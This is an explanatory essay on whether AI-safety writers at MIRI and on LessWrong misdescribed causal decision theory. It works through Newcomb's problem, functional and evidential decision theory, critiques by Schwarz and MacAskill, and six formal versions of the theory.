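# Has AI-safety writing misrepresented causal decision theory?

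## What is causal decision theory, and who says it has been misdescribed?

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that one should choose the act whose effects one expects to be best. Nobody in this debate disputes that advice for most choices, such as whether to take an umbrella. The theory is distinctive only in unusual cases where an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does nothing to bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, and David Lewis published versions of CDT between 1978 and 1981, and James Joyce published a book on it, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in 1999.

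CDT and its rivals evaluate options in much the same way. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and one should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theories differ over how these probabilities should depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines CDT as the view that the relevant dependence is "causal rather than merely evidential". Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival, is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, whether or not the act affects how they turn out.

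Since 2008, writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, and the discussion forum LessWrong have argued that causal decision theory fails and needs replacing. Some philosophers reply that these writers are attacking a version of the theory that its defenders don't hold. Their objection is to how the theory is described, and it can be right or wrong whichever decision theory is correct.

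### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in which CDT and EDT recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) describe it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. A player may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts of such choices were right 99% of the time has already forecast what the player will do. She put the million in box B if she expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise she left it empty. She has since gone away, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

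The average takings are easy to work out. Players who take one box find it full 99 times in 100:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Players who take both find the million only when the predictor has slipped up:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares give the one-boxers' figure as $999,000 in one place. This is a slip that doesn't affect their argument, and they give $990,000 a little further on.) A follower of EDT does the same calculations before choosing. Learning that she had taken one box would be very good news, so she takes one box.

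A follower of CDT instead reasons that box B is already full or already empty, and that her choice has no effect on which. If *p* is the probability that it is full, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second figure is $1,000 larger whatever *p* is, so she takes both. In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky suggests imagining that box B has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that the player takes both boxes.

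Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers usually end up richer. Their standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares report and credit to Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. One-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the larger. On this view, the two-boxer made the best choice available to her, and being offered less money doesn't mean she reasoned badly.

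### The third theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that takes the million but still treats choice as a matter of what depends on what. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Their favourite example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if they work properly, both will show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence". It holds when two things reflect the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other.

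An accurate predictor, they argue, is like the second calculator, because the predictor has a model of the player's reasoning that produces the same result as the reasoning itself. So an FDT agent asks what would be true if her reasoning led to "take one box", and supposes that the predictor's model gave the same answer. Box B would then be 99% likely to be full. If her reasoning led to "take both", box B would be 99% likely to be empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as for a follower of EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

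FDT requires supposing that a mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This is impossible, because a function has the output it has by necessity. Philosophers call a statement about what would happen under an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and they name this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

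FDT and EDT both recommend taking one box, but they differ in which correlations matter to a choice. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) compares them with CDT on this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose an act is correlated with a good outcome but doesn't cause it. Under CDT, that correlation is irrelevant to the choice. Under EDT, it always matters. Under FDT, it matters only when it runs through the output of the agent's own decision procedure.

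The usual example for distinguishing EDT from FDT is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the textbook reading, a follower of EDT abstains because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because the lesion does not depend on a prediction of their choice and its effect is the same whether or not they smoke. Defenders of EDT dispute the textbook reading. They argue that an agent who knows how much she wants to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, and that smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with them. After working through the case, they call it "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

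Two more cases come up often in this dispute. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that box B is full. In the prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, two people who reason exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

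The twin case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, as Lewis pointed out in 1979. Defecting brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so the same causal argument applies. The transparent-box case is stranger, because FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT there. A player who sees that box B is full can take $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and both CDT and EDT recommend the larger sum. The FDT agent still asks what would happen if her decision procedure, given the sight of a full box, produced one choice or the other. If it produced "leave the thousand", the box would be full 99 times in 100, and the other time she would find it empty and take the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If it produced "take both", the average would be $11,000. So she leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. Many people find this incredible, and it accounts for much of the heat in the debate.

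| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent boxes, box B full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain (disputed) | smoke |

### The texts under attack

The writings in question range from a blog post to an article in a leading philosophy journal, so it would be odd to hold them all to one standard. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the earliest, the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He said that two-boxing was the "dominant consensus" among decision theorists and that rational agents should win instead of losing reasonably, but he added that he would not go into the whole literature and that the post was not a knockdown criticism of CDT. Yudkowsky (2010) did go into the literature in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which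 set out a forerunner of FDT over more than a hundred pages. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, published it.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) for artificial intelligence researchers. They wanted to know what procedure an ideal decision-maker would follow, so that engineers could build systems that approximate it, and they argued that neither CDT nor EDT describes such a procedure. They call CDT the "modern academic standard" and grant that it often finds the best action available, but they list cases in which they think it goes dangerously wrong.

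*Functional Decision Theory* drew most of the criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares first posted it in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. It has one section on what is wrong with EDT and another, titled "Impossible Interventions", on what is wrong with CDT.

The journal article developed alongside it. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced a draft by Soares and the decision theorist Benjamin Levinstein in March of that year, and reported that FDT beat all earlier theories in every case they considered. In May, Soares and Levinstein (2017) took a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* to a philosophy workshop. It opened by declaring that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples". The finished article, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* without the word "fatal" in its abstract. This small change bears on the charge of misrepresentation,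 because a philosopher who thinks CDT survives its counterexamples can accept the later sentence more easily.

### The critics

Most of the specific complaints come from Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he published this one on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their account had difficulty gaining support among philosophers.

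Schwarz complains that the paper wrongly describes causal decision theorists as requiring people to imagine impossible situations, and that it ignores nearly all of the detailed formulations of their theory. He adds that it presents CDT and EDT as theories that everyone agrees are faulty. But he also calls many of Yudkowsky's blog posts gems, grants that the paper makes a significant point, and thinks a few more rounds of revision could have made it publishable.

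Schwarz was reading a manuscript that did not match the public text word for word. For instance, he quotes a sentence about which dilemmas are "fair" that is worded differently in the May 2018 version. But the sentence behind his main charge appears in the public version almost exactly as he quotes it.

MacAskill published his critique in September 2019, after Carl Shulman suggested a quick attempt to work out why the rationality community and academic decision theorists disagree. He says he is not much of a decision theorist and apologises for being sloppier than he would be in a philosophy paper. Nearly all of his objections are to FDT itself. He argues that it has bizarre consequences and doesn't settle what an agent should do even in the cases meant to motivate it. His one complaint about the comparison with CDT is that the two theories are "not playing the same game", since CDT assesses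 individual acts while FDT, on his reading, assesses procedures for choosing them.

The most recent critic is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose June 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, quotes Schwarz's paragraph on impossible situations in full, endorses it, and adds a short argument about what CDT holds fixed. The rest of the post attacks FDT, calling its vague parts empty and its clear parts absurd. The three critics therefore don't independently support the same charge of misdescription, because MacAskill makes a different point and Bentham's Bulldog draws on Schwarz.

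All three mostly argue that FDT is false or unfinished. MacAskill's best-known example is a case he calls Bomb. A player must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that the player would take the right-hand box, and left a note saying so. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns, because if her decision procedure chose "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have planted a bomb. In Schwarz's milder case, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and an FDT agent would refuse. He thinks refusing would be insane, but says this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other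 accepts.

These may be excellent reasons to reject FDT, but they have no bearing on whether Yudkowsky and Soares described CDT correctly. Readers who find both kinds of criticism in one blog post can easily mistake the strength of one for the strength of the other. Schwarz keeps them separate. He says that being unconvinced was no reason for him to recommend against publication, because he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers that do get published.

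### Four kinds of complaint

The complaints that do concern description come in four kinds, and different evidence settles each.

A *false attribution* credits CDT with a claim that the theory does not make. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a causal decision theorist asks us to imagine an agent's physical action changing while "holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function". Schwarz replies, "Who says that?" Checking such a complaint requires reading what causal decision theorists wrote and asking whether the claim follows from it, even if none of them put it in those words.

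*Narrow selection* means treating one version of a theory as representative of all of them. Schwarz's example is that Yudkowsky and Soares use only the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, which Schwarz considers sketchy compared with those of Lewis, Joyce or Skyrms. An author has to pick a version to calculate anything, so the complaint matters only if another version would have led to a different conclusion.

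An *omission* leaves out a reply or an earlier work that readers needed to judge the argument. Schwarz points out that the paper never mentions Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which he thinks FDT closely resembles. Readers can easily confirm this from the list of references. It is hard to say how much the omission matters, because no paper cites everything and failing to cite a forerunner of FDT does not by itself misdescribe CDT.

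A *disputed verdict* is a disagreement about the right answer to a case. The philosopher Arif Ahmed gave an example in 2014, which Schwarz retells in *Dicing with death*. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and is waiting for you there. For a small fee, you can leave the choice to a coin toss that Death cannot predict, which cuts your chance of dying from nearly certain to one half. CDT seems to imply that you should refuse to pay, because if you are undecided between the two cities, you already think that each gives you an even chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a close relative of the case and call the refusal "wildly irrational". Schwarz denies that CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic answer in this or any other case. Two people can disagree like this while describing the theory in the same way, so a disputed verdict becomes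 a misdescription only when an author presents it as agreed.

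## How did the rationalist texts before 2015 describe causal decision theory?

Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, introduces causal decision theory by its verdict on one case and never states its general rule. He says most decision theorists hold that one should take both boxes and that the predictor is just rewarding people with irrational dispositions, and he identifies this view as causal decision theory. Someone who knew only the post could not apply the theory to other kinds of decisions, though the omission seems fair for a blog post. He gives his imaginary two-boxer the argument that two-boxers actually make (taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether B is full or empty), and he points readers to a doctoral thesis that summarises the main positions.

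*Timeless Decision Theory*, from two years later, should be held to a stricter standard. Yudkowsky addressed it to "students and professionals" of decision theory, so he needed to include the rule.

### Stating the rule

Yudkowsky gives the rule twice in the 2010 paper, once in English and once in symbols. The English version, "Take actions which you expect to have a positive physical effect on the world," is a poor summary because several options may have positive effects, and CDT recommends the best of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual wording, which requires an option to do at least as well as every other. CDT also counts effects whether or not they are physical.

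Even the word "effect" is open to dispute in a description of CDT. In the blog post *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz notes that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel seems to count only the causal consequences of an act, and that most other definitions of causal expected utility are not restricted in this way. Schwarz's own loose version, in *Why would you do that?*, is that we want to know how good the world would be if we chose one act or the other. He is happy with CDT but still worries about how exactly to spell it out, so a one-line description shouldn't be judged too harshly.

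The symbols do better. Write *u*(*x*) for the value of an outcome *x*, and *a* for an act. Yudkowsky's two rules are then:

EDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ *u*(*x*) × *p*(*x* | *a*)

CDT: expected utility of *a* = Σ *u*(*x*) × *p*(*x* | do *a*)

The first uses the probability of the outcome given the news that one does *a*. The second uses Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable by intervention and changes only that variable's effects. To apply it, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, deletes the arrows that lead into the act, and sets the act to *a*.

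In Yudkowsky's diagram of Newcomb's problem, the player's state of mind at 7 a.m. influences both the prediction and the choice she makes at 8. Cutting the arrow from her state of mind to her choice doesn't change what is in box B. Yudkowsky supposes that she is a committed causal decision theorist and that the predictor knows it, so box B is certainly empty. She takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 and taking only box B pays nothing. This is the right answer for CDT. The English gloss misstates CDT, but the formula corrects it by ranking all the options and letting *x* be any outcome. A reader of the whole paper can also correct the gloss, since Yudkowsky states the rule properly elsewhere: "Choose the action whose anticipated causal consequences have maximal expected utility."

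One could also argue that Yudkowsky selected his sources narrowly. He quotes Nozick, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce at length, but then takes his formula from Pearl. However, he warns readers by heading the section as a translation of the standard analyses into the language of causality, and the translation gives the verdicts that causal decision theorists accept in both of the cases he works through.

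*Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and the pseudonymous crazy88, went much further. It repeats the 2010 gloss almost word for word, omitting "physical", and then says that CDT is more complex than EDT, partly because philosophers have formulated it in several ways that are equivalent only under certain background assumptions. It uses the version based on counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were different from how it is. In this version, the agent considers how probable it is that box B would contain the million if they took one box. The choice cannot affect the box, so the probability is the same for both options. The FAQ sets it at one half, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as it would with any other probability.

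The FAQ then names the alternatives. Lewis and Skyrms divide the world into states that already contain the causal information, Sobel uses a technique called imaging, Leonard Savage uses unconditional expectations, and Pearl's networks are a newer approach. Schwarz's 2018 complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares had ignored nearly all the detailed formulations would not apply to this FAQ.

Their sentence on Lewis is accurate. They say that his agent weighs acts by her unconditional credence in dependency hypotheses, which are hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on what she does. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2014) gives a formula of this kind in *Some issues with causal decision theory*. It multiplies the probability of each causal hypothesis *H* by the value one would expect from the act if *H* were true, then adds up the results. Pruss also points out that if *H* says someone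 has brainwashed the agent into not choosing the act, the act may have no expected value under *H*. His natural repair is to drop such hypotheses and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

In the same year, Soares used diagrams again in the blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. In his example, a fortune teller reads people's destinies from their palms, and surgery could give you a lucky palm without changing your destiny. A good destiny pays $100, a bad one pays $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. Soares tells the agent to replace the choice in the diagram with a constant "yes", calculate the average payoff ($45), do the same for "no" ($55), and choose the option with the higher average. This is a clear and correct account of how the graphical version works. He mentions in half a sentence that causal counterfactuals "can be formalized in many ways", which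 is about enough on the subject for a blog post.

### A case that CDT wins

Near the front of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky presents a case where CDT looks good, which a hostile description would probably leave out. The case is a version of the smoking lesion that uses chewing gum instead of cigarettes, because smoking does cause cancer and he didn't want readers' knowledge of this to interfere.

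In his story, a first study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of everyone else. A second study finds a gene, CGTA, that most chewers carry, and gives these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects people in both rows. Chewers die more often only because the gene causes abscesses and also makes people chew. (The two studies can't describe the same population, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. The slip does no harm, and the FAQ of 2013 copies it.)

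A causal decision theorist cuts the arrow from the gene to the chewing and keeps her original estimate of whether she has the gene. If half the population has it, her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so she chews. A follower of EDT, at least at first sight, treats chewing as evidence that she has the gene. If 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry it, her risk is about 85% with gum and 15% without, so she does not chew. Yudkowsky gives a very fair account of why people find causal decision theory attractive. He says that the causal rule "seems to serve us better" here, and he also reports the defence of EDT on which its followers would chew after all.

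### Joyce's dialogue

The most important reply in these texts is a passage from Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky quotes full paragraphs of it in both 2008 and 2010. In the passage, Rachel has taken the extra $1,000, while Irene has refused it and is rich. When asked why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that the psychologist who made the prediction knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but that this implies nothing about what she should have chosen, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

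Directly below this passage in the 2008 post, Yudkowsky writes that Rachel "envies Irene her choice, and only her choice". He argues that the predictor responds to nothing about Irene except what she will choose, so there is nothing else to envy. But he words this conclusion as a report of Rachel's attitude, and the report is wrong, because Joyce has just had her deny envying Irene's choice. The error does little harm because the post quotes Joyce's own words just above it. By 2010 Yudkowsky described the attitude correctly, writing that Rachel "envies only Irene's options", much as someone with the abscess gene might envy someone without it.

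Another, longer-lasting mistake concerned an argument by Gibbard and Harper, whom Yudkowsky also quotes. They concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky says their argument "seems to be" that the predictor despises rationalists. He replies that the predictor is indifferent to how people reason and responds only to which boxes they will take, so someone who took one box because it came first in the alphabet would also get the million.

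This is true, and Gibbard and Harper can agree with it. In their view, taking one box is irrational whatever reasoning leads to it, and a predictor who rewards that choice rewards irrationality without being hostile to anyone. Yudkowsky refutes a claim about the predictor's attitude to a method of reasoning, but their claim was about an act. The 2008 post gives the same answer more briefly. The attribution is false in both places, but it matters more in the research paper, where the rebuttal is part of the argument that Newcomb's problem is a fair test.

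### Endorsing oneself on reflection

That argument leads to the central demand of *Timeless Decision Theory*, which is for reflective consistency. Yudkowsky calls a way of making decisions "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. He acknowledges that this wish is not always a sign of irrationality, and gives a counterexample. A superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you pick between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences. Any sensible agent in that position would wish she decided alphabetically for the day, but that doesn't make her usual way of deciding irrational.

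Yudkowsky therefore limits the demand to problems where the payoff depends only on what sort of choice the agent makes, not on how she arrives at it. His version of Newcomb's problem qualifies, but he points out that Nozick's does not quite, because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who will decide by tossing a coin. He grants that no agent can do better than a causal one on a narrower class of problems, where only the acts people actually perform affect the payoff. He declines to say that he has shown CDT to be irrational, and claims only that it fails his test on some problems. Some of these occur in real life, because other people can partly guess what we are going to do.

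Yudkowsky could follow the theory's consequences carefully when he wanted to, as one of his examples shows. In 10% of games, the predictor waits and fills box B after seeing the choice. A causal agent who doesn't know which kind of game she is in takes one box, since a 10% chance of causing a million is worth far more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, and she gets $1,000,000 every time. Now a friend offers, before any prediction, to tell her which kind of game it will be. In nine games out of ten she would learn that the prediction comes first, take both boxes, and get $1,000. Her average would fall to $100,900, so she ought to pay the friend not to tell her. Causal decision theorists can accept this derivation. Yudkowsky calls the result "a terrible sign", which is disputed, but he marks the verdict as his own opinion with the words "in my book".

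Yudkowsky is less careful when he discusses Joyce. He writes that everyone involved accepts that Rachel is reflectively inconsistent, but that "for some reason" this doesn't trouble Joyce. Joyce had agreed that Rachel has the wish, but he had not agreed to a test that Yudkowsky was only then inventing. The passage Yudkowsky quoted a few lines earlier also gives Joyce's reason for being untroubled. The quotation ends before a sentence in which Joyce says that the wish might give Rachel a reason to change her type before the prediction. This omission isn't serious, because Yudkowsky says in both texts that causal decision theorists favour binding oneself in advance.

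### Correction from inside LessWrong

A few years later, Muehlhauser posted a draft section of the FAQ on LessWrong, *Decision theory and "winning"*, and asked for comments. The draft quotes more of Joyce, including the missing sentence, and says that it "mischaracterizes their position" to claim that most decision theorists don't care about winning. According to the draft, they do care, but they distinguish the winning decision from the winning type of agent. The draft also quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, two philosophers who reject this defence. They argue that if everyone knows one strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it.

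In the comments on the FAQ, crazy88 explained that students of academic decision theory might use it, so it had to represent standard positions accurately. One reader thought that CDT contradicted itself when the predictor was perfect, because it seemed to give some chance to winning $1,001,000. In reply, crazy88 said that a causal agent can be certain she will never get that sum. She is also certain that she is a two-boxer and that box B is therefore empty, so she takes both boxes because $1,000 is better than nothing. The reader thanked crazy88 for the explanation. Another reader preferred to locate decisions in algorithms instead of at a point in time, and crazy88 answered that this was a real disagreement but a bad place to start, and that "it's important that we don't attack straw men".

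The pseudonymous commenter probably shouldn't be counted as a philosopher, but made the corrections a philosopher would have made. Schwarz published his corrections in 2018, and MacAskill published his in 2019.

The finished FAQ also handles a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom better than the 2010 paper does. In the puzzle, the predictor may act before or after you choose. A second, infallible predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or you will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. Yudkowsky says that this gives a causal decision theorist a "puzzling dilemma", since each choice seems to make the other one rational. The FAQ explains that CDT's advice depends on how likely you think you are to make each choice. Bostrom doesn't specify these probabilities, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from his puzzle.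 For a related case that does specify them, the FAQ reports replies by Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius and says that opinions are split.

### Independence and the academic standard

Soares's 2014 post does not continue the trend. It names no philosophers, let alone any who defend CDT. Its main example is a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which you and your copy each hold a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player. If *p* is the chance that the copy gives its token away, giving yours is worth 200*p* dollars and keeping it is worth 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*). Keeping is worth exactly $100 more whatever *p* is, so a causal agent keeps the token. Both players therefore end up with $100, when they could have had $200 each by giving their tokens away.

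The arithmetic is right. Soares then explains it by saying that CDT assumes that "all nodes uncaused by its action are independent of its action". This is true of the calculation, which uses the same *p* for both options, but false if it means that the agent believes the two choices are unrelated. She may be certain that her copy will do whatever she does, and still keep her token because she thinks this correlation gives her no influence over the copy. Soares wrongly suggests that she overlooks the correlation when he has her reason that the copies "act independently" and says that she fails to note that their choices must be equal. He could have avoided this mistake, since crazy88 had already explained the same point about the perfect predictor on LessWrong.

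Soares also overstates how widely people accept the theory. He says that economics, statistics and philosophy "all assume (or, indeed, define)" that rational people use CDT, and two sentences later he calls it "broken". Yudkowsky had called two-boxing the dominant consensus in 2008. In 2010 he wrote that it would be unfair to describe the field as polarised between CDT and EDT, and mentioned Nozick's proposal to weigh the two together and the philosopher Andy Egan's hope for a third theory. The draft for the FAQ says that "many (and perhaps the majority of)" decision theorists support CDT. A blog post doesn't need references, but Soares's shouldn't tell lay readers that philosophers all assume a theory they have argued about since the 1970s. The post doesn't name EDT, the other side of that argument. Soares and Fallenstein included it the following year, when their abstract described "two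 standard formulations" of decision theory and found fault with both.

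## Which version of causal decision theory do the papers describe, and does the choice matter?

Soares's 2014 post used Pearl-style diagrams for its calculations, and *Functional Decision Theory* did the same three years later. Schwarz complains that the paper mentions only Pearl's theory when there are many detailed formulations of CDT. He calls Pearl's theory "comparatively sketchy" but doesn't explain why.

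The complaint is a little too strong for the public version of the paper. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on Gibbard and Harper for their general formula for expected utility, quote Joyce's book at length, and acknowledge a debate, going back at least to Lewis, about how to represent causes. But they calculate only with Pearl's version of CDT, which they call "perhaps the most complete account" and among the easiest to formalise. They also credit Pearl with explaining how to work out what causes what from observation and experiment, which may be why they find his account complete. Schwarz was presumably comparing the theories as accounts of choice.

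### Six formulas

Every version of CDT weights values by probabilities and adds them up. The versions differ over what the probability is a probability of.

Gibbard and Harper's version, from 1978, developed a suggestion that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The arrow stands for a counterfactual, so P(A □→ O) is the agent's probability that outcome O would result if she did A. V(O) is how much she values O.

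This works only if there is always a fact about what would result. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example of how it fails otherwise in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Someone offers to sell you a bet for $100. It pays $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so you would lose either $99 or $100. But suppose that nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then it is neither true that you would lose $99 nor true that you would lose $100. Both counterfactuals get probability zero, so the sum is zero, and the bet is rated as good as keeping your money.

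Lewis's formula of 1981 avoids the problem:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. He let these hypotheses include chances, so one of them can be that the bet would give you an even chance of losing $99 or $100. The bet is then worth −$99.50, so you refuse it.

The Ks in Lewis's formula must be dependency hypotheses, not just any list of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Newcomb's problem with a different list, in which the prediction is either right or wrong. If we put these possibilities into the formula with their natural probabilities of 99% and 1%, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so CDT seems to recommend taking one box. This is a mistake because whether the prediction is right depends on what the player does. If box B is full, she makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong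 by taking both.

Skyrms divides the possibilities by what the agent can influence:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × V(C and K and A)]

Each K is now a full description of the relevant things she can't influence, and each C is a way the things she can influence might turn out. She works out how good A would be given each K, then averages over the Ks, using the same probabilities for the Ks whichever act she is considering. Skyrms thought ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to base a theory on, but Gallow quotes him accepting both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's, provided he could supply his own analysis of the counterfactuals.

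Sobel sums over whole possible worlds and uses a special causal conditional:

U(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ w) × V(w)

Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that "A ⇒ B" is true if B is already the case and would remain so if the agent did A, or if B is not the case but would come about as a causal consequence of A. He argues that the causal requirement either makes no difference, which turns the theory into Gibbard and Harper's, or is harmful, because the probabilities can then add up to less than one. Suppose you can have $1 or 50 cents, and you are 90% sure that you will take the 50 cents. On the strictest reading, worlds that you would reach only by acting differently are left out of the sum. The dollar then scores 10 cents and the 50 cents scores 45, so on that reading you should take the smaller amount. (Schwarz writes 0.4 instead of 0.45, which doesn't affect his point.) He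 is sure that Sobel can't have meant this. Still, a philosopher's detailed formulation is not always safer to calculate with than Pearl's.

Joyce also sums over worlds, but he gets the probabilities by a method called imaging:

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(w) × V(w)

To find Pᴬ by imaging, one moves the probability of every world in which the agent does not do A to nearby worlds in which she does. Causal relations determine which worlds count as nearby. Sobel also used imaging, for cases that involve chance. One advantage of imaging is that it doesn't require a fact about what the chances would be. Joyce thinks, for example, that if you had one more child than you ever will, there is no fact about the chance that she would become a dentist.

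Joyce does not always write the theory the same way, however. His slides for a talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), state CDT in Lewis's form, as a sum over dependency hypotheses.

Pearl's version is the one from the papers:

U(A) = Σ P(O | do A) × V(O)

It looks unlike Lewis's formula because it has no Ks. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal graph together with its probabilities expresses a dependency hypothesis. An agent who isn't sure which graph is right can therefore give each graph a probability and take the average. Levinstein and Soares give exactly this rule in a footnote to a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*:

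U(A) = Σ P(G) × [Σ P(s | do A, in graph G) × V(A and s)]

In Yudkowsky's 2010 example, the predictor fills box B after seeing the agent's choice in 10% of games. Under the rule, the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to a graph with an arrow from her choice to the box, and 0.9 to a graph without one. Taking one box gains her $999,000 on the first graph and costs her $1,000 on the second. The average gain is $99,900 − $900 = $99,000, so she takes one box.

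Yudkowsky and Soares chose Pearl's account of CDT. Schwarz can reasonably find that account thin, but philosophers who work on CDT use Pearl's methods too. The encyclopedia reports that Joyce drew a causal graph for the twin prisoner's dilemma in 2007, and that Joyce and Gibbard later argued that treating an act as an intervention enriches the theory.

### One answer to Newcomb's problem

Let *p* be the player's probability that box B is full. In all six versions, *p* is the same whether she is considering taking one box or two.

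| Version | Why *p* is the same for both choices |
|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | "If I took one box, B would be full" is true exactly when B is full, and so is "If I took both, B would be full" |
| Lewis | The two dependency hypotheses are "B is full whatever I do" and "B is empty whatever I do" |
| Skyrms | The contents of B are outside her influence |
| Sobel | If B is full, it would remain full whichever choice she made |
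| Joyce | In the nearest worlds where she chooses differently, B has the same contents |
| Pearl | Cutting the arrows into her choice leaves B as it was |

Every version therefore values one box at *p* × $1,000,000 and both boxes at $1,000 more, just as Yudkowsky and Soares find with Pearl's.

Lewis (1981) suggested in the abstract of the paper setting out his formula that the versions of causal decision theory "have more in common than meets the eye". In the paper, he granted that causal decision theorists disagree about the nature of dependency hypotheses, but called these disagreements "small matters" compared with what they shared. Gallow proves that the formulas agree if, roughly, there is a fact about what the chances would be after each act and the agent has no special information about the future, such as a reliable tip about how an untossed coin will land.

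Brad Armendt gave the differences more weight. He counted four versions (Gibbard and Harper's, Skyrms's, Lewis's and Sobel's) and thought them very much alike in spirit, but he called their differences "philosophically significant". He and Lewis can both be right, because people who agree about which boxes to take may still disagree about what makes a counterfactual true. Schwarz himself groups several versions together earlier in his report, saying that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce would all agree that an act's expected utility is a matter of what would be the case if one chose it.

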